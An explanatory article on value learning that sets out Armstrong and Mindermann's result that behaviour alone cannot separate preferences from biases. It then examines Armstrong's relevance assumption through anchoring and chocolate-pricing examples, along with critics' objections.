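# Telling preferences from biases: the assumption that influences a person never weighs are not part of their values

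## Why can behaviour alone not tell a preference from a bias?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person or group values from data about them, mostly records of what they do, so that a machine can act on those values. People make mistakes, often repeatedly, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which acts were mistakes. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a rule for separating biases from values, called the relevance assumption. Under this rule, an influence is a bias, and not part of a person's values, if it changes their choice without going through the process they use to weigh options. The rule responds to a problem that Armstrong had helped to state two years earlier.

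*Anchoring vs Taste* (Armstrong, 2019) compares two invented film scenes that affect how much a viewer afterwards offers for a bar of chocolate. In the first, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel to find out. The viewer offers £3 if the wheel stops at £100 and £1 if it stops at £0.01. Most people would call the £2 gap an error caused by anchoring, the pull of a recently seen number on a later estimate or price. In the second scene, a character bites into the bar, revealing whether it contains nuts. The viewer offers £3 with nuts and £1 without, which looks like plain taste. Armstrong designed the scenes to match, so in each one a single detail changes and the price moves by the same amount. An observer who has only the prices has no ground for calling the wheel a source of error and the nuts a source of pleasure, because the viewer may just like naming prices close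 to numbers they have recently seen.

### Policies, planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised the puzzle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. In their terms, a policy fully describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function represents the agent's preferences or values by scoring each outcome or action; in their set-up, it gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner maps a reward function to a policy. It takes a set of values and returns the behaviour of somebody who pursues those values in a particular way, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a forgetful or short-sighted one returns a policy that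 earns less.

A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy π when p(R) = π. The observer wants to know R but sees only π, and so has one equation with two unknowns, p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further watching would add nothing. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. The chocolate buyer's prices are therefore compatible with a love of chocolate, a hatred of chocolate or a strong interest in stamps, each combined with a suitable way of turning values into acts.

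This matters to anyone who wants to build a machine that serves the buyer, because the machine has no safe default policy. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann carry over a result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. One of the paper's reviewers, in comments published by NIPS (2018), thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and that the new contribution was the paper's results about simplicity, discussed below.

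Researchers had long known that many reward functions can explain the same choices, even if everybody chooses rationally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the disciplines in econometrics and machine learning that infer preferences from sequences of choices, and counts this ambiguity as an open problem in both. Some of it is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which action is best. More of it goes away if the analyst can observe a rational agent in enough different environments. Ambiguity that comes from irrationality is different, because it may remain however much behaviour the analyst observes.

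Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning technique of recovering a reward function from behaviour, nevertheless works on real problems. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The theorem does not rule out such methods because the engineers fix the planner in advance, by assuming that people choose what is best for them, with some noise. That assumption is probably close enough for driving to work, but it fails where people err systematically, as the chocolate buyer may be doing.

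### Degenerate decompositions

Some of the decompositions that fit a policy are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann single out three because they are so easy to construct.

The indifferent planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it can be paired with a reward of zero for everything. On this account the chocolate buyer wants nothing. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest reward at that moment. It also returns π when paired with a reward function that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. On this account the buyer's only desire is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it without error. Reversing both signs gives the anti-greedy pair, in which the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the reward function gives −1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. On this account the buyer hates everything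 they do, and does it because their planning always picks the action they want least.

Reversing the signs of any decomposition, including the right one, leaves the behaviour unchanged. The negative of a planner p, written −p, does with a reward function what p would do with its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If the sensible account of a mother is that she wants her children to thrive and is a bit disorganised about it, her behaviour fits just as well with wanting them to suffer and being extremely bad at making that happen.

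### Alice's call

The extremely inept mother is implausible, which makes the result easy to dismiss. But Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which both accounts of the person are realistic.

Alice is playing poker against Bob, and they have reached the last decision of the hand. The shared cards on the table are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the king of clubs and the king of hearts, which give her a full house. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has played the hand with great confidence. Alice can call, in which case the cards decide, or fold and give up the pot. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and think that a big win would flatter him and help her chances with him later in the evening. These aims are opposed in this hand, since the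 first requires Alice to win the pot and the second requires Bob to win it.

| How Alice judges Bob's hand | If she wants the money | If she wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| By the odds of the cards: she expects to win | She calls | She folds |
| By Bob's confidence: she expects to lose | She folds | She calls |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations of belief and desire. She could still be a money-lover who trusts the odds or an admirer who trusts her reading of Bob, so both beliefs and both desires remain possible.

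Watching Alice play other hands, or asking her what she wants, might not reveal her motive. She might have played hard all evening even if she wanted Bob, so that his final victory would feel earned, and she might take Bob as a consolation prize even if she wanted money. If asked, she might mislead the questioner, as people have good reason to do about poker strategy and sexual attraction. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that an observer of a real Alice could probably tell what she wants, for instance from what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But the observer would be relying on many beliefs about what people tend to want and how well they tend to pursue it, and those beliefs are what is in question.

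Another possible solution is to examine how Alice reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write her as a short program, in two versions. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both versions call in this hand, but a reader of the code can see which Alice wants the money. However, the reader is trusting that the variable labelled as the probability of winning really represents that probability, and a brain has no such labels.

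Even a complete and correctly labelled program can leave it unclear whether an agent's behaviour comes from a preference or a bias. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a different button until the outsider presses the switch again, which changes it back. Maybe the agent values the original button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. Maybe it values the other button and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or maybe the switch changes what it enjoys, and it is rational throughout. Looking inside the agent provides more facts to reason from, but someone still has to decide which of them count as wanting.

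### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It is reasonable to try the same rule on the inept mother, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails to rule her out in at least one respect. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

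Whatever the simplest decomposition of π is, one short instruction produces π from it by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines of code turn π into the indifferent pair, the greedy pair or the anti-greedy pair. Each of these degenerate pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest decomposition. In any programming language where these operations add at most c bits (the paper calls such a language "c-reasonable"), no decomposition is simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c bits. A sensible decomposition and its negative, which has the signs reversed, also differ in complexity by at most c bits.

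This result is proved on the condition that the programs are written in a reasonable language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible decomposition is written "0" and everything else takes a million characters, and there the result would be false. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, but the operations involved are so elementary that the condition is a mild one. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise long running times as well as long programs. The result still holds for the indifferent pair, and for the other two if the planner may read the source code of the reward function. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's less formal version, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models. He thinks it suggests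 that those techniques would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, which they label a conjecture: Occam's razor favours the degenerate decompositions because the sensible one is much more complex. They could hardly prove this, since a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and having one would nearly solve the original problem. Instead, they argue that a sensible decomposition has to contain a lot of detail about human error, such as how strongly anchoring affects a given person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this detail also looks contingent, because judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person who has just heard a good argument. And centuries of effort have produced no simple method for inferring values from behaviour. The reviewer who had praised the simplicity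 result at first called the underlying assumption strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, according to the published comments from NIPS.

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, later made the same point more briefly, writing that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour does. His example is another chocolate buyer, this time at an auction whose rules reward honest bids. The announcer mentions a high or a low number and describes the bar as "sweet" (milk chocolate) or "sour" (dark). The buyer bids more after a high number, and more for milk chocolate.

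The effect of the number has two possible explanations. Either it biases the buyer, or the buyer is rational and gets satisfaction from naming prices near numbers heard recently. The higher bid for milk has three possible explanations. The buyer may prefer milk, may prefer dark but have the pleasant word "sweet" and the unpleasant word "sour" bias the bids toward milk, or may prefer the taste of dark but actually enjoy a chocolate more when somebody calls it sweet. Combining these explanations gives six possible buyers who would all bid identically. Identifying the real one takes about 2.6 bits of information (the base-two logarithm of six) that the bids do not contain.

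### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for forecasting AI progress, thought the argument for the stronger claim was faulty. Every degenerate pair contains π. The indifferent planner, for example, is an instruction to output π, so a program for that planner must generate π. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour might be to run their true planner on their true reward function. The true decomposition would then be the simplest, and each degenerate pair would be the true decomposition plus some extra code. A search through programs from shortest to longest would therefore find the true one first. The paper's proof does not rule this out, because a pair can be within c bits of the minimum without being the minimum.

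He also argued that the arguments for the conjecture do not establish it. They show that the sensible decomposition is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so they need to compare the decomposition with the shortest program for the behaviour. Showing that the decomposition holds more information than the policy is not enough either. Any program that generates a policy also specifies one way of generating it, which the policy itself leaves open, yet the length of the shortest such program is by definition the policy's complexity.

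He added that if the argument discredits simplicity as a guide to human values, it should also discredit it as a guide to the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws applied to initial conditions. Here too, one can always build a degenerate alternative, with empty initial conditions and a single law stating that the whole history happens, or with the whole history as the initial condition and laws that do nothing.

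Armstrong replied that the physicist has a different task, which is to predict events. The human equivalent is predicting a person's policy, which the observer has already done, and splitting that policy into values and errors doesn't improve any prediction. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need their split too, because they want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and the degenerate physics gives useless answers to such questions. He seems to be right, but a smaller disanalogy remains. A physicist can set up new conditions and observe the result, whereas no one can install a new reward function in Alice, keep her planner fixed, and watch what she does.

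Armstrong's argument about information was that a sensible decomposition lets one calculate how far the person falls short in each situation, and these shortfalls form an intricate pattern. The degenerate pairs produce no such pattern, since the indifferent and greedy pairs give no shortfall anywhere and the anti-greedy pair gives the same shortfall at every step. Unless there is a simple way to compute the intricate pattern from the policy, the sensible decomposition must be longer than the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo said that this begged the question, because if the shortest program for the policy uses the true planner and reward function, it already contains the information needed to compute the pattern. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely, given that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to bias. Their remaining disagreement on this point rested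 on intuition.

Armstrong's remaining reply was that simplicity cannot separate a decomposition from its negative. Kokotajlo objected that any theory in any science has a doubly negated version, and that this does not trouble scientists. But in most sciences nobody has to choose between the two versions, because they make the same predictions. Here the choice matters because the sign determines whether a machine helps the children or harms them. There is also no obvious reason for the benign version to be shorter, since a program that searches for the largest number is no longer than one that searches for the smallest.

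Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the conjecture as the paper argues it, because the argument is missing the step from "complex" to "more complex than the behaviour". But that does not make simplicity a working method. For it to work, the true decomposition would have to be the shortest program for a human being, and brains were not obviously built as a reward function with a planner attached. Kokotajlo himself doubted the hypothesis. He expected a mature theory of the mind to have many components, and people could dispute which of them a machine should be faithful to. Even if the true decomposition were the shortest, it might be shorter than the alternatives by only a few bits, and a change of programming language can erase a difference that small. Anyone who still relies on simplicity is making an assumption about how people work, and behaviour cannot test that assumption because every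 candidate decomposition predicts the same behaviour.

### Normative assumptions

People tell preferences from biases every day. They judge that a friend wants to be on time but is hopeless at it, and other friends agree. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* sets out a graded series of cases, and he predicts how people would judge them, though he did not run a survey. In one, a buyer pays more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, and almost everyone would call that a bias. In another, the buyer pays less because the seller is rude, and opinions would probably divide. In the last, the buyer pays more because the chocolate tastes better, and hardly anyone would see a bias. The behaviour has the same form in every case, so its form cannot explain why people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some prior beliefs about what others want and about what counts as roughly rational.

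People rely on such beliefs without noticing, even when an experiment seems to settle the question. Suppose the auction buyer can choose which number the announcer reads out. A buyer who enjoys naming prices near that number should choose a low one, to get the same enjoyment while paying less. A buyer with an ordinary anchoring bias might pick at random, unaware that the number has any effect. A random pick therefore looks like proof of bias, but it also fits a buyer who enjoys naming prices near the number and likes picking at random when asked. Armstrong agrees that this second explanation sounds contrived, but he says it sounds that way because of what the experimenter already assumes, such as that people want more money and are fairly efficient at getting it.

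People disagree about how much an analyst must assume. A commenter on Armstrong's informal post argued that a few everyday observations would be enough: someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, evidently does not have the reversed reward function. Armstrong replied that it is easy to exclude any particular absurd explanation, but many others remain that are simpler than the truth. By the time an analyst has excluded them all, they have in effect specified the right answer by hand. The commenter's argument also assumes that people are not systematically working against themselves, which the sandwich example does not establish.

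*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 2018 result and concludes that a method must either assume a model of how rewards lead to behaviour or learn one from examples in which the rewards are already known. The paper takes the second approach and shows that a system can then infer rewards even from very poor performances, provided that the new behaviour is of the same kind as the behaviour in the examples. A researcher can state the true reward for a robot arm reaching towards a target, but for a person's life someone would have to decide what the true rewards were before training began. That decision would carry the same assumptions into the data.

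Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if it is used to choose between decompositions that produce the same policy, so it cannot be learned from behaviour. "People are fully rational" and "nobody really cares what number a wheel stopped at" are both normative assumptions, and either could fit everything a person does and still be false of that person.

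## What does the relevance assumption say?

We cannot tell from prices alone that the wheel misleads the chocolate buyer while the nuts please them, so Armstrong's 2019 model describes how the buyer arrives at a price. It represents the buyer as a much simplified human with two internal parts. The modeller picks out what matters in a situation, and the assessor returns a valuation. The relevance assumption is a rule about what passes between them.

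### How the agent sets a price

The agent produces a price in four steps:

1. An input goes to both the modeller and the assessor. It consists of a film scene and a question about how much the agent would spend on the bar in the scene.
2. The modeller draws up a list of key variables and sends it to the assessor.
3. The assessor sends back a price.
4. The modeller states this price as the agent's answer.

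The assessor therefore gets information both directly from the input and from the modeller. The route from the modeller, called the decision channel, carries the factors that the assessor is meant to weigh. A factor meets the pass-through condition if the modeller sends it along this channel.

In the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. (Armstrong leaves out details a real person would add, such as the kind of chocolate.) But the assessor has also received the film, and returns £1 if the wheel stopped at £0.01 and £3 if it stopped at £100. In the nut scene, the modeller sends the question together with a yes-or-no variable for nuts, and the assessor returns £1 for "no" and £3 for "yes".

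| | Wheel scene | Nut scene |
|---|---|---|
| What varies in the film | The wheel stops at £0.01 or £100 | The bar is without or with nuts |
| What the modeller passes on | The question | The question, and whether the bar has nuts |
| Price | £1 or £3 | £1 or £3 |
| Does the varying detail meet the pass-through condition? | No | Yes |

The assessor receives the film in both scenes, so the nuts and the wheel both reach the assessor by the direct route. Only the nuts also arrive through the decision channel.

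In Armstrong's agent, the price depends on the nut variable in the modeller's list. In a slightly different agent, the modeller could list the nuts while the assessor ignored the list and reacted to the sight of a hazelnut in the film. The nuts would still meet the pass-through condition, even though listing them would not affect the price. Telling the two agents apart would require deleting the nut variable from the list, leaving the film unchanged, and checking whether the price changed. Armstrong does not discuss this case. He also assumes that names such as "the modeller" and "the film" correctly describe the agent's parts.

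### The condition on the reward function

An observer who knew all of this wiring could still deny that the wheel is a source of bias. They could claim, without contradicting the wiring, that the buyer likes naming prices near recent numbers and satisfies this liking without the modeller ever listing the wheel. Armstrong rules out this claim with a normative assumption, the relevance assumption: if the modeller does not pass on a key variable, that variable is not relevant to the agent's reward function.

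A "key" variable is probably best understood here as one that affects the price, because Armstrong applies the rule to the wheel on the ground that the wheel changes the assessor's answer. He also describes the modeller as listing all the key variables, but if it literally did so, no key variable could be missing from the list.

The rule can also be written as an equation. Let *a* be an action, such as offering £2 for the bar. Let *x* be a factor that reaches the assessor only outside the decision channel, and let *y* be everything else about the situation. The relevance assumption requires that

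R(*a*, *x*, *y*) = R(*a*, *x*′, *y*)

for every action *a*, every *y*, and any two values *x* and *x*′ of the factor. In other words, the reward for an action does not vary with the factor when everything else stays the same.

In the wheel scene, *x* is the number on the wheel. Any offer, such as £2, must be worth as much to the buyer after the wheel stops at £100 as after it stops at £0.01. If the buyer liked naming prices near recent numbers, the reward for an offer would depend on where the wheel had stopped and the equation would fail, so the assumption rules out such a preference.

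However, the buyer's offer does change with the wheel. If the reward function does not depend on the wheel, the planner must cause the change. The planner contains all of the agent's biases, so Armstrong can classify the wheel's influence as one of them.

The assumption gives a reason to leave a factor out of the reward function, but no reason to include one. If the agent values nothing that the modeller leaves off the list, then the list contains everything the agent values, but it may also contain things the agent does not value. Armstrong therefore concludes only that the taste for nuts is *likely* a preference.

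Two cases show why he needs the qualification. A careful shopper may deliberately weigh the date on the wrapper, but they care about freshness and use the date only as a clue to it. If they learned that the shop had printed the wrong date, they would stop caring about it. Another shopper may weigh the nuts, but the extra £2 comes from a false belief that nuts make chocolate good for the heart. The relevance assumption doesn't settle whether the date or the nuts are part of these shoppers' values, because both meet the pass-through condition.

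One advantage of the rule is that it identifies a bias by how the influence reaches the person's decision. In the planner formalism, a bias is a difference between an agent's planner and a perfectly rational one. An observer can measure that difference only if they know the reward function, which determines what a rational agent would have done. But many accounts of a person's true preferences start with their apparent preferences and then remove the biases. Armstrong points out in *What are biases anyway* (2021) that such accounts become completely circular if they also define biases in terms of preferences. The relevance assumption avoids this circularity because an observer who can see the modeller's list can call the wheel's influence a bias before knowing anything about what the buyer values.

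### An agent that weighs the wheel

Armstrong also describes an agent that behaves the same way as before, with prices of £1 or £3 in each scene, but is wired the opposite way. In the nut scene, its modeller sends only the question. In the wheel scene, its modeller sends the question and a variable recording whether the wheel stopped at £0.01 or £100. Under the relevance assumption, the nuts are now the source of a bias, and the agent probably cares about the wheel.

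Armstrong accepts that for this agent the number is a matter of preference and the nuts are an irrational influence, but he would not call the agent human. A critic could instead treat this reversed verdict as proof that the rule is absurd, since nobody's enjoyment of nuts is an error.

Armstrong's answer is more reasonable than it may sound. When this agent works out what chocolate is worth to it, it takes into account the number someone has just spun in a film. A glimpse of hazelnuts also changes the price it arrives at, but its modeller doesn't select the nuts as relevant. The agent is odd, but if it exists, the description "it cares about recent numbers, and nuts distort its judgement" fits it at least as well as the usual one. Armstrong also has to accept this verdict to be consistent. If he rejected it because chocolate eaters obviously care about nuts, he would be relying on his knowledge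 of chocolate eaters instead of the rule.

Armstrong explains what he means by "human" in a follow-up, *Humans interpreting humans* (2019). People largely agree about one another's states of mind. They agree, for example, that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and that somebody who is drunk is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong attributes this agreement to evolution. Different people judge one another with much the same mental machinery, and each person tends to judge others with the machinery they use to assess themselves. He therefore adds another normative assumption, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the real ones. When he guessed what a human would want in the two film scenes, he was right about the agent that lists the nuts and wrong about the agent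 that lists the wheel, so he calls only the nut-listing agent human.

The rule's success with the nut-listing agent is weak evidence for it, because Armstrong decided what that agent's modeller would list. He designed the agent to look human, and the rule then gave the same verdict that humans give. In the same follow-up, he writes that researchers often make an agent more human-like by choosing convenient scenarios and adjusting the formal model. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as they acknowledge that they are projecting their own assessments of human rationality onto the agent. The chocolate scenes therefore explain the rule but don't test it, since a test would need an agent whose wiring the tester had not chosen.

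### The 2018 version

A year earlier, in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (2018), Armstrong had tried to separate anchoring from preference with a different rule. That rule also depends on what happens inside the agent, but it doesn't use a modeller or a list.

The agent receives an object X, which could be a bottle of wine, a book, a box of chocolates, a keyboard or a trackball, as in the original anchoring experiment. It also receives a random whole number *n* between 0 and 99. It then says how much it would pay:

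price = ¾V(X) + ¼*n*

Here V(X) is the agent's valuation of the object, which does not depend on the random number *n*. Suppose V(X) is £20. If *n* is 80, the agent offers £15 + £20 = £35. If *n* is 10, it offers £15 + £2.50 = £17.50, half as much.

Armstrong supposes that the agent keeps track of three facts about the object: how much the agent needs it, what emotion the sight of it produces, and how it compares with similar objects. A separate subroutine (a self-contained piece of the program) turns each fact into a number, and the agent averages the three. The random number could enter in several places without changing the price. For example, every subroutine could contribute three-quarters of its usual figure, and one of them could also add three-quarters of *n*. The average is then ¾V(X) + ¼*n*, whichever subroutine adds the extra amount. If the usual figures are all £20 and *n* is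 80, two subroutines produce £15 and the third produces £75, which again gives an average of £35.

Armstrong considers four wirings and judges them by where the random number enters. If it enters need or similarity, anchoring is a bias, because the number has no bearing on how much anyone needs a keyboard or on what similar keyboards are worth, so it only adds noise. If it enters the emotion subroutine, the wiring suggests, "at least weakly", that anchoring is not a bias, because a recently heard input could plausibly affect somebody's feelings, as a scream certainly would. If people really did enjoy naming prices near numbers they had just heard, one would expect the number to enter through emotion. Armstrong finds the remaining wiring uninformative.

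In *What are biases anyway*, he later described anchoring in two ways that roughly match these wirings. It can be the same kind of thing as a preference, or a systematic flaw in the rules of thumb people use to estimate quantities. The 2018 rule can distinguish between these and show where a flawed estimate went wrong, while the relevance assumption only places the error somewhere in the planner.

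One commenter asked whether the 2018 rule treats the emotion subroutine as the agent's true utility function and everything else as the means of pursuing it. Armstrong said no, since that subroutine stands for short-term feelings. His answer leaves the rule without a general statement of what an agent values. He found the rule philosophically unsatisfactory because his only reason for trimming out the noise was that it gave the right answer in this one case. In a sequel, he looked for a better reason in the agent's model of itself.

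The important difference between the rules is who decides what is relevant. Under the 2018 rule, an analyst decides whether a random number is relevant to need, using their own knowledge of keyboards and numbers. Under the 2019 rule, the agent's modeller has already decided, and the analyst reads the decision off the list. The analyst no longer needs an opinion about what should affect what, but has to accept the modeller's choices, including strange ones.

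The rules can therefore disagree. Suppose a buyer hears a scream from the street just before naming a price for a chocolate bar. Frightened, they offer £1 instead of the £3 they would otherwise have offered. Their modeller has sent only the question of what the bar is worth. Under the relevance assumption, the scream cannot matter to the reward function, so the £2 drop is the result of a bias. Under the 2018 rule, the scream has affected the offer through emotion, as one would expect, and this counts weakly in favour of treating the drop as part of what the buyer wants. Neither rule takes into account whether frightened people really get less out of chocolate or whether the fright lowers an offer for a bar they will eat next week, when they are calm.

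The relevance assumption and the 2018 rule can also disagree in the other direction. A traveller with no idea of local prices sees a number on a spinning wheel and knowingly uses it as a guide to what chocolate costs there. The number is random and enters through the comparison with similar objects, so it is noise under the 2018 rule. But the traveller's modeller has passed it on, so the relevance assumption does not exclude it.

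### Identical behaviour, different verdicts

Both rules break the principle that two algorithms should count as the same if they give the same output for every input, which Armstrong calls algorithmic equivalence. The agent that lists the nuts names the same prices as the agent that lists the wheel, yet the relevance assumption excludes different factors from their reward functions. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong notes that using people's internal models in this way also conflicts with some version of functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does. The conflict is limited to versions that consider only inputs and outputs. Most functionalists also count a state's effects on other internal states, and the two agents differ in those effects.

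Armstrong gives up the principle because it would block the distinction he wants to draw. Any rule that uses only behaviour must give the same verdict for both agents. Under the rule "people are fully rational", for example, the wheel and the nuts both count as preferences for both agents. An observer needs some fact about how the agents work to conclude that the wheel misleads one and matters to the other.

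Observing a person's internal structure does not remove the need for a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour fits every reward function, given a suitable planner. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* extends the point to algorithms that turn reward functions into behaviour. Each planner corresponds to a class of algorithms with the same inputs and outputs, so replacing planners with algorithms gives the observer more possibilities and no basis for choosing among them. Armstrong hoped that an observer who could see the internal structure would need only relatively light assumptions. One such assumption is that people don't value anything their modeller leaves off the list, which is lighter than a catalogue of everything they do and don't care about.

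A commenter on the 2018 post doubted that an observer needed to look inside the agent. They argued that with enough different inputs, an observer could always work out which of the four wirings a person had, because the wirings would lead to different behaviour in some situation. They suspected that the four cases seem different to us only because we expect such differences in behaviour. They asked for an example of a structural difference that no input could reveal, and were not sure they would care about one if it existed.

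The commenter has a point about Armstrong's examples. If a random number raises somebody's estimate of how much chocolate they need, it might also make them pack more of it for a journey. If the number works through similar objects, it might change their guess about what a neighbour paid. Armstrong agreed that an observer could detect the internal wiring in his examples, but attributed this to how clean and simple they are. Detection becomes much harder in a messier algorithm with a few almost irrelevant connections between its parts. In practice, he wanted to combine behaviour with brain structure and brain scans to learn more than behaviour alone would reveal. He allowed that the extra evidence might add nothing for a superintelligent AI that could analyse every counterfactual universe, but thought real systems would still benefit from it.

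This is a good answer to the practical half of the objection. There is another, which Armstrong does not give in the exchange. Even if the commenter is right and clever experiments always reveal the wiring, the observer learns only that a number enters through need, or that the modeller leaves the wheel off its list. The observer still has to decide whether that sort of influence is a bias, and no further experiment on the agent's behaviour will settle the question.

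The commenter's doubt about whether to care is harder to answer. The two chocolate buyers could in principle behave identically in every possible situation, including how they answer any question, and it is not obvious why their values should then differ. Armstrong replied with the extreme case of a program containing a self-contained world that never affects its output. By algorithmic equivalence, that world would be irrelevant. Anyone who thinks its inhabitants would matter has a reason to reject algorithmic equivalence as a general guide to what is important. But the example shows only that something inside a program can matter without affecting its output, not that a chocolate buyer's wiring determines what the buyer wants.

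Someone who keeps algorithmic equivalence can still study brains as a shortcut to learning about behaviour they have not had time to observe, but they cannot comfortably keep the relevance assumption too. If the two buyers behave the same way in every possible situation, algorithmic equivalence implies that they have the same values. The relevance assumption excludes nuts from the values of the buyer whose modeller lists only the wheel. Together, the two assumptions would imply that the buyer whose modeller lists the nuts does not value them either.

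## How much does the assumption settle, and what must be added?

Under the relevance assumption, the wheel's influence is not part of the chocolate buyer's values. The assumption does not determine what the buyer does value, which a machine bidding on their behalf would also need to know.

We can simplify Armstrong's example to two offers, £1 and £3, and count how many sets of rankings the buyer's behaviour leaves open. The buyer can face four situations: the wheel stops at £0.01, the wheel stops at £100, the bar has no nuts, or the bar has nuts. If the buyer is never indifferent, their reward function ranks one offer above the other in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of rankings. The buyer's behaviour excludes none of them, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the observed offers.

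The relevance assumption requires the same ranking in both wheel situations. That allows two possibilities for the wheel scene and four for the nut scene, making eight combinations. To narrow these down, the observer has to assume something about the buyer's competence. Suppose the buyer makes the offer they value more whenever the modeller has passed on the factor that varies. Then £1 is the better offer for a plain bar and £3 for a nutty one, which leaves two possibilities.

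| Situation | Actual offer | Better offer, if £1 is the unbiased price after the wheel | Better offer, if £3 is the unbiased price after the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel stops at £0.01 | £1 | £1 | £3 |
| Wheel stops at £100 | £3 | £1 | £3 |
| No nuts | £1 | £1 | £1 |
| Nuts | £3 | £3 | £3 |

Either way, the buyer makes exactly one mistake, in the wheel scene, where they bid either too much after seeing £100 or too little after seeing £0.01. The two assumptions are enough for a machine to identify the wheel's influence as a bias and ignore it, but not to work out what to bid.

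Picking one possibility out of 16 takes four bits of information. The relevance assumption supplies one bit and the competence assumption supplies two, so one is still missing. The relevance assumption rules out more possibilities when an irrelevant factor can take more values. A wheel with 100 stopping points allows 2¹⁰⁰ sets of rankings, and the assumption cuts these to two, but it doesn't determine which of the two is correct.

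The auction with six possible buyers gives a similar result. Suppose the modeller lists the kind of chocolate, but not the announced number or the word "sweet" or "sour". The relevance assumption then excludes every buyer who enjoys naming prices near the number or who enjoys a chocolate more because somebody called it sweet. Two buyers remain, so the observer still doesn't know which chocolate the buyer prefers. One prefers milk chocolate, and the other prefers dark but bids more for milk because the words mislead them.

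### Zero and negated rewards

The relevance assumption rules out two of the three degenerate decompositions that fit any behaviour. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the buyer does and 0 for anything else, so an offer of £1 earns 1 after the wheel stops at £0.01 and 0 after it stops at £100. The assumption rules this out because the reward depends on the wheel. The anti-greedy pair fails for the same reason, with rewards of −1 and 0.

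Both pairs fail only because the wheel changes what the buyer does. If the buyer only ever saw the nut scene, the greedy reward would vary only with the nuts, which the modeller passes on, and the assumption would allow it. Combining degenerate pairs can also produce an absurd decomposition that the assumption allows. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest, in response to people who hoped to exclude such pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Here, if the greedy pair applies in the nut scene and the indifferent pair applies in the wheel scene, no reward depends on the wheel.

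The assumption does not rule out the indifferent pair, since a reward of zero for everything does not vary with the wheel or with anything else. It also permits the negation of every reward function it permits, because if R(*a*, *x*, *y*) = R(*a*, *x*′, *y*), then −R(*a*, *x*, *y*) = −R(*a*, *x*′, *y*). The 8 possibilities in the count therefore include a buyer who would rather offer £3 for the plain bar and £1 for the nutty one, but gets both offers wrong.

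Seeing the agent's internal structure does not rule out the indifferent pair either. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* describes an observer who can see an agent's whole algorithm, but with no labels on its parts. The observer could label two tiny pieces "beliefs" and "preferences", treat them as merely passing information along, and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it does not have to specify where the real boundaries lie.

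### Factors that are only evidence

A factor that the modeller passes on may only be evidence about something the person values, like the date on a chocolate wrapper. Price can also work this way. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar wines may pick the more expensive one because they think more expensive wine is usually better.

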